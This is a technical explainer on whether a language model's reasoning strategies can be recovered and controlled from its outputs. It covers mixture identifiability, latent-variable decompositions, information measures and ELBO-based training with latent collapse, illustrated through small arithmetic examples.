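# Identifying and controlling a language model's reasoning strategies from its outputs

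## What it means to find a model's strategies in its outputs

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and, at the usual settings, picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Fifty answers to the same question will therefore differ. Most of the differences are in wording or layout, but some are in method, as when one proof of a theorem uses induction and another uses contradiction. Researchers have begun to ask whether they can identify these methods from the answers, even though no part of the model is labeled "induction", and whether a user could then choose among them.

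A small sum is enough to show the problem. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, use the task of adding 3, 7, 2 and 8. One solution runs from left to right:

3+7=10; 10+2=12; 12+8=20

Another adds in pairs:

3+7=10; 2+8=10; 10+10=20

A third procedure could add from right to left: 8+2=10; 10+7=17; 17+3=20. All three reach 20, so an observer can't identify the procedure from the answer. The first step doesn't distinguish the first two solutions either, since both begin with 3+7=10. Anyone who samples a model two hundred times on this sum will collect a mixture of such traces, with no labels showing which procedure each one follows. A reader can sort these traces by eye, but doing the same with two-page proofs is much harder.

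### The response distribution and its decomposition

The response distribution, p(y|x), is the probability the model gives to each possible complete response y to an input x. The probability of one response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the input and the tokens before it.

A strategy is the broad, reusable procedure a response follows, as opposed to its wording, layout or length. Adding from left to right, for example, is reusable because it works on any list of numbers. The boundary is less clear in ordinary mathematics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in the mathematical tools (algebra or geometry), in how they set the problem up (an auxiliary function or direct substitution), or in viewpoint (coordinates or synthetic geometry).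 Rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 changes none of these. When pairs of annotators applied the definition to 80 pairs of solutions, they agreed on 80% of them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The definition is therefore usable but imprecise, which makes it somewhat unclear whether a method has recovered strategies from real mathematics.

The next step is to suppose that an unobserved quantity z lies behind each response. Statisticians call this a latent variable, and here the hope is that it will stand for the strategy. A decomposition rewrites the response distribution as a choice of z followed by a response that depends on z:

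p(y|x) = Σ_z r(z|x) · g(y|x,z)

The first factor, r(z|x), is the router, which gives each input a distribution over the values of z. The second, g(y|x,z), is the generator, which writes the response given the input and z. Suppose a model uses each of the three addition procedures a third of the time and always lays a procedure out in the same way. Then the router gives each value of z a probability of 1/3, the generator puts all its probability on one trace per value, and each trace comes up a third of the time. (If z is a continuous quantity, as in Altabaa and Lafferty's experiments, an integral replaces the sum.)

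The router depends on the problem x because procedures suit some problems better than others. Every term in 3x+6=21 is divisible by 3, so a solver can easily divide first or subtract first. Dividing first in 3x+5=20 produces fractions, so a model may rarely do it. The router's probabilities would differ between the two equations, but "divide first" would be the same procedure in both.

Training a decomposition usually also requires an encoder, q(z|x,y), which estimates z from an input and its finished response. The encoder is not used after training.

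The formula does not require z to be a strategy. It would also hold if z recorded whether the model separates its steps with semicolons or line breaks.

### Some quantities, with small numbers

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that appeared. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the three-way sum above, two of the three procedures start with a 3, so an opening 3 has probability 2/3 and a surprisal of 0.41 nats. After "3+7=10", the next number is 10 or 2 with even odds, so either one has a surprisal of 0.69 nats. The rest is arithmetic that the model can predict almost perfectly, so its surprisal is close to zero. The total is 1.10 nats, the logarithm of 3, and all of it falls at the two places where procedures diverge. Altabaa and Lafferty's training method relies on this pattern. In ordinary prose, though, a surprising token may just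 be an unusual synonym.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the same sum, learning the procedure removes all 1.10 nats of uncertainty about the trace. If the model also chooses at random between semicolons and line breaks, learning the procedure still removes 1.10 nats and learning the separator removes 0.69, so both count as information about the response.

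KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are equal. If a model uses each of two procedures half the time and a decomposition reproduces them in the ratio 90 to 10, the divergence of the model from the decomposition is 0.51 nats. A faithful decomposition keeps the divergence near zero.

Pass@k, a term from the training and testing of reasoning models, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which set out the standard way of estimating pass@k, gives examples of programming problems that a model solved on a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For the hardest of these, pass@100 is about 0.39.

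The second is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on automatically checked answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for this method, which replaces a learned model of human preferences with a function that verifies the result. The reward does not depend on the procedure, so left-to-right and pairwise addition earn the same credit for writing 20.

RLVR can still change the mixture of strategies a great deal. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) explains how mathematically, treating a model as a set of weights on strategies that all problems share, like a router that ignores x. Training multiplies each strategy's weight by an exponential factor that grows with the strategy's average success. For example, strategy A might always solve 80% of the problems and never the rest, while strategy B always solves the rest and never the first 80%. At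 equal weights, every problem has an even chance of being solved, so pass@1 is 0.50 and pass@10 is above 0.99. If training shifts the weights to 95% for A and 5% for B, pass@1 rises to 0.77 but pass@10 falls to 0.88, because the model now rarely uses B on the problems that need it. The trade-off arises because all problems share the same weights. Liu proves that if each problem had its own separate policy, the idealized training would never lower success on any of them.

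Liu's model fixes the list of strategies in advance, so it cannot show whether training ever creates a new one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this empirically and found that, for the RLVR-trained models it examined, the base models could already sample the same reasoning paths. This result is limited to six training algorithms of the time, but it explains why people want to control strategies. If a model already has a useful procedure but rarely uses it, a way to select that procedure could help more than further sampling.

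### Four questions that need separate answers

An investigator can distinguish a model's strategies from its outputs only if the outputs vary by strategy. A model that always adds from left to right shows only one strategy for addition. A small sample can also miss variation. If a model uses a procedure once in 200 attempts on average, there is only a 39% chance of seeing it in 100 attempts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counted the distinct strategies that four models used on a set of 20 mathematics problems, and found 144 in the original run, 167 after a second run and 177 after a third. Any such count therefore depends on how many samples the investigator takes.

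**Can a method find variation in procedure without labels?** When a person sorts traces into piles, that person supplies the labels. The task is harder for a method that receives only inputs and responses, because it must learn to track procedure rather than punctuation, length, or any other difference between responses.

A recovered label may not keep its meaning across problems. Suppose z=1 goes with left-to-right addition on the list 3, 7, 2, 8 and with pairwise addition on the list 4, 1, 6, 5. The label separates the procedures perfectly within each problem, but it doesn't identify the same procedure across problems. Altabaa and Lafferty call this weak recovery, meaning that for each input, some renaming of the labels matches z to the strategies, but the renaming may change with the input. Strong recovery requires a single renaming that works for every input. Neither kind requires z=1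 to mean a particular procedure, because the names of the labels are arbitrary.

**Does setting the label change the strategy?** A collection of finished solutions describes a model but doesn't let the user control it. A generator that takes the strategy label z as an input does, provided that setting z to "pairwise" produces pairwise addition, carried out correctly. The obvious alternative is to ask for a strategy in the prompt, which requires no decomposition.

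A positive answer to one of these questions does not imply a positive answer to the next. For example, a model's outputs might differ clearly by strategy even though every method that works without labels picks up differences in length instead. A prompt might also reliably switch a model's strategy even if nobody has recovered the model's latent structure.

### What "from the outputs alone" can mean

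The least demanding form of access is sampled text, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used in *The CoT Encyclopedia* (a different Lee and a different Kim from the annotation study above). A language model read written solutions and proposed contrasts between them, such as top-down versus bottom-up. The researchers turned these descriptions into numerical vectors, clustered them, and had a language model classify each solution under the resulting headings. They could then predict which strategy a model would use on a question and steer the model by prompting. Anyone who can query a model can do this, but the method relies on a second model's notion of what a strategy is, which is a sort of label. So does any study that uses an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two solutions follow the same strategy.

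Even the text may be incomplete. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude, the visible "thinking" text is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought", which is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's API reference describes reasoning tokens in encrypted form. With such models, an outsider collects a shorter y than the model produced, and a strategy the model tried and dropped in the hidden part may not show in the collected text.

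Token probabilities give the surprisal of any response directly. Counting whole responses is not a workable way to estimate p(y|x), because two sampled proofs are unlikely to match word for word. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports that models with downloadable weights provide these probabilities in full, some commercial interfaces provide them only for the few likeliest tokens, and others provide none, which leaves repeated sampling as a rough substitute. OpenAI's reference lists them as an option for message text, but in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user of its developer forum quotes an error message saying they are unavailable for reasoning models in the GPT-5 series, the models whose strategies one would most like to study.

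The third possibility is permission to fine-tune (continue training) a copy of the model. The original stays frozen and supplies responses and surprisals, while the copy learns to act as router and generator. Altabaa and Lafferty work this way, though their method only loosely fits the phrase "outputs alone". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box (queries and answers), grey-box and white-box. It places token probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data in the grey-box level, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) in the white-box level, along with full access to the model's internals. Altabaa and Lafferty use their own loss function and feed z into the copy as an extra pseudo-token, so by this scale they need white-box access, which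 in practice means a model with downloadable weights, even though their method never requires anyone to interpret its internals.

All three differ from reading activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between taking in text and assigning probabilities to the next token. Interpretability researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to detect some property in those numbers, or they alter the numbers and observe how the output changes. Altabaa and Lafferty also train probes on strategy labels to check that the model's activations contain information about strategy, but they don't use the probes to build the decomposition. Text and token probabilities alone can't distinguish two models that have identical response distributions but compute them differently.

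### Displayed strategy and underlying computation

The trace 3+7=10; 10+2=12; 12+8=20 shows left-to-right addition. The network could have produced this text by adding the numbers that way, using each written subtotal in the next step, or by computing 20 through some parallel route before the first token and then writing the steps only for presentation.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives an architectural reason to expect a gap between a model's written reasoning and its internal computation, because the network spreads its computation over many components at once but produces text in sequence. The gap need not be large or constant, though. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that the text and the internal state change together more closely on a harder benchmark, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that unfaithfulness alone does not justify rejecting written reasoning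 altogether.

A strategy recovered from outputs is therefore one that the text displays, and it may differ from the procedure the network uses internally. How much this matters depends on the use. A student who asks for a proof by induction only needs the written proof to use induction. Altabaa and Lafferty also suggest that strategy-level control might one day help with safety, by permitting some reasoning paths and excluding others. The difference matters for that purpose, because removing a procedure from the text does not show that the network has stopped using it.

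## Why the same outputs fit many different strategy decompositions

Suppose a model solves the earlier sum of 3, 7, 2 and 8 in only two ways. Strategy A adds from left to right, and strategy B adds in pairs. The model also varies its layout, so that a short trace contains only the sums and a long trace copies out the list first. Each of the four possible traces (A short, A long, B short, B long) has a probability of 1/4. An observer who samples enough traces can learn these four probabilities to any precision, and the outputs for this input contain nothing else to learn.

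### Several exact decompositions of four traces

In the decomposition the observer wants, z is the strategy. The router picks z=1 or z=2 with equal probability. If z=1, the generator writes A short or A long, and if z=2, it writes B short or B long, with equal probability in each case. Each trace then has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which matches the model.

A decomposition that uses z for length fits equally well. With z=1 the generator writes A short or B short, with z=2 it writes A long or B long, and each trace still has probability 1/4. The generator could also ignore z and write any of the four traces with probability 1/4. The table adds two more decompositions, and for all five the KL divergence of the model from the decomposition is zero.

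| What z records | Router | What the generator writes for a given z | Information about the response (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 1/2, 1/2 | Either trace with that strategy | 0.693 |
| Length | 1/2, 1/2 | Either trace of that length | 0.693 |
| An arbitrary pairing | 1/2, 1/2 | A short or B long; A long or B short | 0.693 |
| Nothing | Any | Any of the four traces | 0 |
| The exact trace | 1/4 each | One trace, with certainty | 1.386 |

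The last column is the mutual information between z and the response for this input. The four traces are equally likely, so their entropy is ln 4 = 1.386 nats. Knowing the strategy leaves two possible traces, with an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, so a z that encodes strategy has 0.693 nats of mutual information with the response. A z that encodes length has the same amount. A four-valued z with one value per trace has the full 1.386 nats, but it only identifies which trace was produced.

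There are also decompositions between these. For example, z=1 could lead to strategy A 90% of the time and z=2 could lead to it 10% of the time. The outputs are unchanged, and z carries 0.368 nats. Any other figure between 50% and 100% would work too, so there are infinitely many exact decompositions. More samples don't help, because they only sharpen the estimates of four probabilities that are the same in every decomposition.

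A rule that prefers the most informative z picks the memorized traces. Limiting z to two values rules those out but leaves strategy tied with length. If the model used strategy A 60% of the time and still split evenly between short and long traces, the rule would pick length, because length would carry 0.693 nats and strategy only 0.673. Altabaa and Lafferty describe the general version of this failure, in which the router and generator are flexible enough to fit every candidate equally well, so the rule picks a length category or formatting marker whenever it carries more information than the strategy.

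The observer could discard the long traces so that only strategy varies. This works in the example because the observer already knows that length is irrelevant. Real solutions also vary in notation, tone and amount of explanation, and someone would have to recognize each of these as irrelevant before removing it.

### Labels that change meaning between inputs

We can add a second input, the list 4, 1, 6, 5, that is as common as the first. Its responses have the same four combinations of strategy and length, again equally likely. If z=1 and z=2 swap meanings between the two lists, the outputs are still exactly right, and z still carries 0.693 nats of information about the response to each input.

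In Altabaa and Lafferty's terms, this is weak recovery but not strong recovery. They write S\* for the reference strategy and assume that an observer can read it off the finished trace. (The assumption can fail: on a list of two numbers, strategies A and B produce the same trace.)

Recovery is rarely perfect, so they also define a distance for each kind:

d_weak = H(z | x, S\*) + H(S\* | x, z)

d_strong = H(z | S\*) + H(S\* | z)

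Here H(a|b) is the average uncertainty about a that remains after learning b. In each distance, the first term measures detail in z that is unrelated to strategy, and the second measures how much uncertainty about the strategy remains after learning z. The weak distance treats the input as known, so it compares labels and strategies one input at a time. The strong distance leaves the input out, so it also penalizes labels whose meaning changes from one input to another. It is never smaller than the weak distance, because extra knowledge can't increase average uncertainty.

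For the two lists, the distances in nats come out as follows.

| What z records | Weak distance | Strong distance |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, same labels on both lists | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy, labels swapped on the second list | 0 | 1.386 |
| Length | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| The exact trace, same labels on both lists | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Nothing (z never changes) | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The strong distance alone doesn't distinguish swapped labels from a split by length, though swapped labels are much easier to repair. It is also smaller for a constant z, which is useless, than for a split by length. The two terms therefore need to be read separately. The distances change gradually. For example, if the labels swapped meaning on only a tenth of inputs, the strong distance would be 0.65. Computing the distances requires knowing S\*, so an investigator can do it only where somebody has labeled the strategies.

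The number of inconsistent labelings grows exponentially with the number of lists. With three strategies and 100 lists, there are 6^100 (roughly 10^78) ways to assign labels list by list, and only six of them give each label the same meaning on every list. Altabaa and Lafferty prove that all such relabelings carry exactly the same information about the response. Since neither the outputs nor this information can distinguish the six consistent labelings from the rest, strong recovery needs another criterion. Their recovery theorem uses a penalty on complicated decompositions.

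### What the classical theorems assume about the components

Statisticians faced this problem with finite mixtures long before language models existed. A finite mixture is a weighted sum of component distributions, such as the distribution of heights in a population made up of two groups. The mixture is identifiable if only one set of weights and components gives that sum, ignoring the order of the components. This definition assumes that the distribution of the observed data is known exactly, so collecting more data cannot make an unidentifiable mixture identifiable.

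The oldest positive results restrict the form of the components. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that finite mixtures of normal distributions are identifiable, as are finite mixtures of gamma distributions. Yakowitz and Spragins found the exact condition in 1968, and *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures* (Yakowitz, 1969) restates it. Finite mixtures from a family are identifiable if and only if the family is linearly independent, meaning that no member is a weighted sum of other members, with negative weights allowed. Normal distributions in any number of dimensions meet this condition, as do the Cauchy and negative binomial families. Uniform distributions do not, because a uniform distribution from 0 to 2 is also an even mixture of one from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 2.

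The four traces show how the condition works. List the probabilities of A short, A long, B short and B long in that order, and consider four possible components:

- strategy A: (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0)
- strategy B: (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2)
- short: (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0)
- long: (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2)

The components for A and B add up to (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), and so do the components for short and long, so the four components are linearly dependent. Halving each sum gives the two decompositions. If the observer could rule out the "long" component in advance, the remaining three would be linearly independent, and the split by strategy would be the only one that fits.

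Using a language model as the generator rules out very few alternative decompositions, because a language model can approximate almost any distribution over responses. These include a distribution that puts all its probability on a single trace and one that copies the whole mixture. A family this broad contains many linear dependences. Altabaa and Lafferty accept that the classical conditions generally fail for expressive pretrained generators. Their method restricts the generator somewhat by starting from the base model and training only low-rank updates (small, constrained changes to the weights). However, they don't prove that the restricted family is linearly independent.

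Teicher's theorem covers only finite mixtures. Teicher notes that mixtures of normal distributions are not identifiable in general. For example, a normal distribution with variance 2 is also a continuous mixture of normal distributions with variance 1 whose means follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Altabaa and Lafferty's theory uses a finite set of labels, but their experiments use a continuous z with 64 dimensions, so the theorem would not cover those experiments even if the components came from a well-behaved family.

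### Several views of one hidden class

Another way to get a unique decomposition assumes almost nothing about the form of the components but requires several separate observations of each case. Suppose a doctor records three symptoms, which occur independently among patients with the same disease. Any association between symptoms in the whole population must then come from the disease, and the doctor can use the pattern of associations to work out how many patients have each disease and how often each disease causes each symptom.

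*Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) builds its results on Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables. Counting the unknowns suggests why three observed variables might be enough to identify a model when two are not. A model with two diseases and two yes-or-no symptoms has five unknowns (how common one disease is, and the rate of each symptom under each disease), but the table of observed frequencies supplies only three independent numbers. With three symptoms, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

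Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of observed frequencies is only a rough guide. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three classes and four yes-or-no variables, which has 14 unknowns. The observed frequencies provide 15 numbers, but the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many settings of the unknowns give the same data. Their guarantee is "generic", meaning it holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, which a randomly chosen setting would almost never hit. It also holds only up to a renaming of the classes and assumes that the number of classes is known.

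One could apply this method to a language model by cutting each response into three parts and treating them as views of the strategy. The parts would have to be independent once the input and the strategy are fixed. This condition fails for language models because each token depends directly on the text before it. If a model adding from left to right mistakenly writes 3+7=11, its next step will probably begin with 11. The two steps then share an error that the strategy does not explain. Allman and colleagues extend their method to hidden Markov models, in which observations depend on a chain of hidden states, but the observations in those models don't influence one another directly either.

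Layout causes a separate difficulty. If long traces are wordy in all three parts, knowing the strategy does not make the parts independent, because wordiness in one part still predicts wordiness in the others. A hidden class that combines strategy and length, with four values, does make them independent. In the four-trace example, this class is again the memorized trace. The theorem would correctly identify this class, but the observer wanted the strategy alone.

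Sampling three whole responses to the same prompt doesn't produce three views of one strategy either, because the model selects a strategy anew for each response. The investigator would need groups of responses known to share a strategy, and that knowledge is a kind of label. The number of strategies is also unknown. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the count of distinct strategies was still rising after a third run.

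### Independent coordinates and auxiliary variables

So far z has been a single label. Researchers who study disentanglement give z several coordinates and hope that each will track one meaningful factor, such as strategy in the first and length in the second. They often encourage this by requiring the coordinates to be statistically independent.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independence between the coordinates of z is not enough to identify them from the outputs. For any continuous z with two or more independent coordinates, there are infinitely many ways to mix the coordinates thoroughly without changing the distribution of z. A generator that takes the mixed coordinates and first undoes the mixing produces exactly the same outputs. For example, rotating a pair of independent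 standard normal variables by 45 degrees gives two new variables, each a blend of the old ones, that are also independent and standard normal.

The same problem arises in discrete form with the four traces. Strategy and length behave like two independent coin flips, and together they identify each trace. This is also true of length and the table's arbitrary pairing, which puts A short and B long in one group and the other two traces in another. The distribution therefore gives no reason to treat strategy and length, rather than the arbitrary pairing and length, as the two basic factors.

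Training may still succeed. The theorem rules out a guarantee for methods that assume only independence, whereas an actual network and objective add many other assumptions. Altabaa and Lafferty similarly read earlier work on disentanglement as showing that useful latent structure usually needs explicit bias or pressure toward information. But the theorem does imply that the outputs alone cannot justify trusting a particular coordinate.

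Nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture, faces the same ambiguity. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) resolves it with an additional observed variable u, such as a time index or a class label. The sources must be independent given u, and their distributions must change enough as u changes. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to variational autoencoders, the latent-variable models that Altabaa and Lafferty's training objective draws on.

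Knowing u can let the observer reject the 45-degree rotation. Suppose that for one value of u both sources have variance 1, and for another value the first source has variance 4 while the second stays at 1. After the rotation, the new variables are still independent in the first case, but in the second case they have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent.

These theorems require u to act only through the sources, with the same mixing function for every value of u. The prompt does not meet this requirement in the decomposition g(y|x,z), even though the router changes the distribution of z from one prompt to the next, because the generator also reads the prompt. The generator can therefore apply a different rotation or renaming of z for each prompt. We can even replace the router with one that draws z from the same standard normal distribution for every prompt,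 and let the generator do the shifting and stretching. The outputs stay the same, but the distribution of z no longer depends on the prompt. Forbidding the generator to read the prompt would restore the assumption, but then z would have to encode the whole problem as well as the strategy.

### Two results on reasoning models

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem designed for reasoning traces, unlike the classical ones. It models a trace as the result of a hierarchy of discrete hidden variables, each representing a choice. A high-level choice might be to use substitution rather than factoring, and a lower-level choice might be which operation to perform or which intermediate result to use next. The theorem states that if eight conditions hold, the distribution of traces determines the hidden variables and their connections, up to a renaming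 of each variable's values.

Several conditions limit what the hidden variables can be. Each variable must be the coarsest deterministic function of the level below it that keeps all the predictive information. Only some combinations of choices may occur. For example, in 58+67, once the solver has 8+7=15, the only valid continuation is to write 5 and carry 1. No two hidden variables may have exactly the same connections, and the independence patterns in the data must come from the structure, not coincidence. Most importantly, every hidden variable must have its own cue, a piece of the level below that is connected to no other hidden variable and has more possible values than the hidden variable does.

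The proof works by finding bottlenecks. Suppose a trace has an opening and a continuation, each of which can be A short, A long, B short or B long, and the model chooses the continuation's length without regard to the opening's. The joint probabilities form a four-by-four table. The A short and A long openings give the same probabilities for the continuation, and so do the two B openings. Two hidden classes are therefore enough to explain the table, even though the opening has four values. In the paper's terms, the table has nonnegative rank 2. Merging the openings that give the same probabilities recovers the strategy. The proof then repeats the procedure one level up, treating the recovered variables as observed.

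In the original four-trace example, however, a trace that starts long stays long. All four openings therefore predict different continuations, so the table has rank 4 and no openings can be merged. If length had a separate cue, a person could use the theorem to identify strategy and length as distinct variables, but would still have to decide which one was the strategy. Separating them improves on a single label that mixes the two, but it depends on the cues.

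The theorem also guarantees uniqueness only among models that satisfy all eight conditions. The decomposition that ignores z still reproduces the outputs perfectly, but the theorem excludes it by assumption. Kong and colleagues' main experiments don't test whether real traces satisfy the conditions. They trained models on three-step string transformations and tested them on unseen four-step combinations, where accuracy was 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 42.6% after further reinforcement learning on three-step tasks. These results are good evidence that training can produce reusable parts, but they don't show that the distribution of traces has a clean cue for every hidden choice. Long written solutions seem likely to violate that condition, because an early slip or a choice of notation can affect everything that follows.

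In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) study which observations can distinguish between the possible behaviors on a finite list. They prove that a set of observations identifies a property if and only if no two behaviors on the list produce the same observations but differ in that property. They call such a pair a collision. The splits by strategy and by length are a collision, so no amount of further sampling can distinguish them.

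One test case uses small logic problems whose answers are true, false or unknown. It tests whether a model changes its answer when an edit changes the correct answer, and keeps it when an edit does not. Only one of seven deterministic policies has this property, but all seven behave identically on the unedited problems. A full design with 36 observations per problem (three versions of the problem, six ways of assigning answers to letters, and two ways of reading the response) distinguishes all seven. Any of 26 pairs of observations is enough to identify the policy with the property. In a balanced set of tests on two language models, 62% of answers to the original problems were correct, but the models met the full requirement in only 32% of cases.

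Luo and colleagues also tested a random mixture of two policies, one that updates correctly and one that never changes its answer. The 36 observations distinguished this mixture from every deterministic policy but did not identify its exact parameters. Luo and colleagues conclude that an audit can recover a mixture only at the level of detail the investigator has declared, because any two mixtures with the same observed behavior are equivalent. This conclusion nearly restates the definition of indistinguishable mixtures, and they tested only one mixture of two hand-written policies, not reasoning strategies. Still, it applies directly to the four traces. A model that flips one coin for strategy and another for length has the same outputs as a model that draws one of four memorized traces, so an investigator can report the four probabilities but not which mechanism produced them. The rest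 of the audit is harder to apply to language models because it needs a list of candidate behaviors. Luo and colleagues warn that policies outside their seven may require more observations, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model might write a proof.

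## Conditions under which training picks the right decomposition

Many decompositions reproduce a model's outputs exactly, so the one that training produces depends on the loss, the networks and the starting point. Latent-variable models are usually trained on a loss derived from the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Altabaa and Lafferty analyze a version of this loss and prove that its minimum recovers the true strategies under a certain condition.

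### The two parts of the loss

During training, the encoder q(z|x,y) proposes a value of z for each finished response. The first part of the loss, the reconstruction term, is the generator's average surprisal at the response once it has that z. The second part is the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the router's, multiplied by a weight β:

loss = average of −log g(y|x,z) + β · KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ r(z|x))

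At generation time there is no finished response for the encoder to read, so the router has to choose z from the input alone. The KL term penalizes differences between the encoder's choices and the router's. If they differed greatly, the generator would learn to depend on values of z that it rarely receives in use. With β = 1, the loss is the negative of the ELBO, and the ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability that the decomposition gives the response.

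The earlier example had four equally likely traces, which combined strategy A or B with a short or long layout. If z records the strategy, the reconstruction term is the remaining uncertainty about the layout, 0.693 nats. The encoder assigns probability 1 to the correct value of z, while the router assigns 1/2 to each value, so the KL divergence is also 0.693 nats. The table gives the losses for the other codes, assuming that the router and generator fit each one exactly.

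| What z records | Reconstruction | KL divergence | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.762 | 1.386 | 2.079 |
| Length | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.762 | 1.386 | 2.079 |
| The exact trace | 0 | 1.386 | 0.139 | 1.386 | 2.773 |
| Nothing | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

No value of β makes the code that records the strategy score best on its own. All four codes tie at β = 1, the memorized traces score best at β = 0.1, and the code that records nothing scores best at β = 2.

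### Deriving the information term

Altabaa and Lafferty derive an identity that explains this pattern. Hold the encoder fixed, and consider only the responses to an input x for which it reports a particular z. Call their distribution p_q(y|x,z). The generator's average surprisal is lowest when it matches this distribution, and the average is then H(Y|X,Z), the uncertainty about the response that remains once the input and z are known. Any mismatch adds a KL divergence, the generator gap. Since H(Y|X,Z) is H(Y|X) minus the mutual information between response and z, the reconstruction term is

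H(Y|X) − I(Y;Z|X) + generator gap

For the KL term, let q(z|x) be the encoder's distribution over z averaged over all responses to x. The logarithm inside the KL divergence then splits in two:

log [q(z|x,y) / r(z|x)] = log [q(z|x,y) / q(z|x)] + log [q(z|x) / r(z|x)]

The average of the first piece is again I(Y;Z|X). The average of the second is the router gap, which is zero when the router matches the encoder's average behavior. Adding the two parts, with β on the second, gives the identity:

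loss = H(Y|X) − (1 − β) · I(Y;Z|X) + generator gap + β · router gap + λ · C(r,g)

The standard ELBO does not include the last term. C(r,g) is larger for more complicated router-generator pairs, and λ is its weight. Altabaa and Lafferty use the term to represent whatever in the architecture and training favors simple solutions.

H(Y|X) is fixed by the base model, so the second term determines how the information in z affects the loss. Each nat lowers the loss by 1 − β when β is below 1, has no effect when β is 1, and raises the loss when β is above 1. If λ is zero and the router and generator can fit every code exactly, no value of β gives an intermediate amount of information a lower loss than both extremes. The loss is lowest with the memorized traces at β = 0.99 and with z ignored at β = 1.01.

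*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about the ordinary ELBO and demonstrates it on a small simulated dataset. Each observation was generated from a hidden yes-or-no variable, with added noise, and shared 0.5 nats of information with it. Training on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but the learned z carried only 0.0002 nats. When the same model was trained to hit a target of 0.5 nats, z carried 0.4999 nats and split into two clusters that closely matched the hidden variable. The results were essentially the same from dozens of random starting points. This remedy requires knowing the right amount of information in advance, and even that would not be enough in the four-trace example, because strategy and length both carry 0.693 nats.

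### Why z tends to go unused

In Altabaa and Lafferty's method, the generator starts as a copy of the base model, which already produces the right distribution of responses without z. If the generator ignores z, and the encoder and router agree, both gaps are zero and the loss is H(Y|X). At β = 1, without the complexity term, no decomposition can achieve a lower loss. Training therefore begins close to a global minimum where the generator ignores z, an outcome called latent collapse. A latent-variable model trained from scratch is also prone to collapse, but its generator starts out poor and may learn to use z as it improves.

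At β = 1, collapse ties with using z, and *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) explains why collapse usually wins. If the generator uses z, the encoder has to infer which values of z could have led to each response. Practical encoders do this imperfectly, and the error adds to the loss. If the generator ignores z, the encoder only has to copy the router, which is easy.

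This penalty is unavoidable in Altabaa and Lafferty's experiments, where the encoder and the router each output a single normal distribution. Averaged over the possible responses, the encoder's output is a finite mixture of normal distributions. Such mixtures are identifiable, so this one can equal a single normal distribution only if the encoder gives the same output for every response. Any informative z therefore leaves a positive router gap and, at β = 1, has a strictly higher loss than collapse.

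Lowering β below 1 makes collapse a worse solution, but training may still be slow to leave it. Suppose the encoder begins to lean toward strategy, reporting z=1 with probability 1/2 + a for strategy A and 1/2 − a for strategy B. Suppose the generator also leans, using strategy A with probability 1/2 + b when z=1 and 1/2 − b when z=2. For small a and b the loss changes by approximately

2b² − 4ab + 2βa²

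Moving only the encoder or only the generator away from collapse raises the loss. Moving both by the same amount a changes the loss by −2(1 − β)a², which is a decrease when β is below 1 and zero when β = 1. The slope is zero in every direction at the exact point of collapse, so training depends on small random differences to get started. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find a similar flatness in the general ELBO at β = 1, where collapse is one of many optima.

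The threshold of β = 1 applies only to generators that can model the data without z. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) also finds that a small enough β prevents collapse, but on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, collapse began only at a β of about 5. The identity explains the difference. A simple generator can't reproduce the images without z, so ignoring z leaves a large generator gap, and encoding information in z lowers the loss even when β is above 1. A pretrained language model has no such gap, so the threshold of 1 applies to it.

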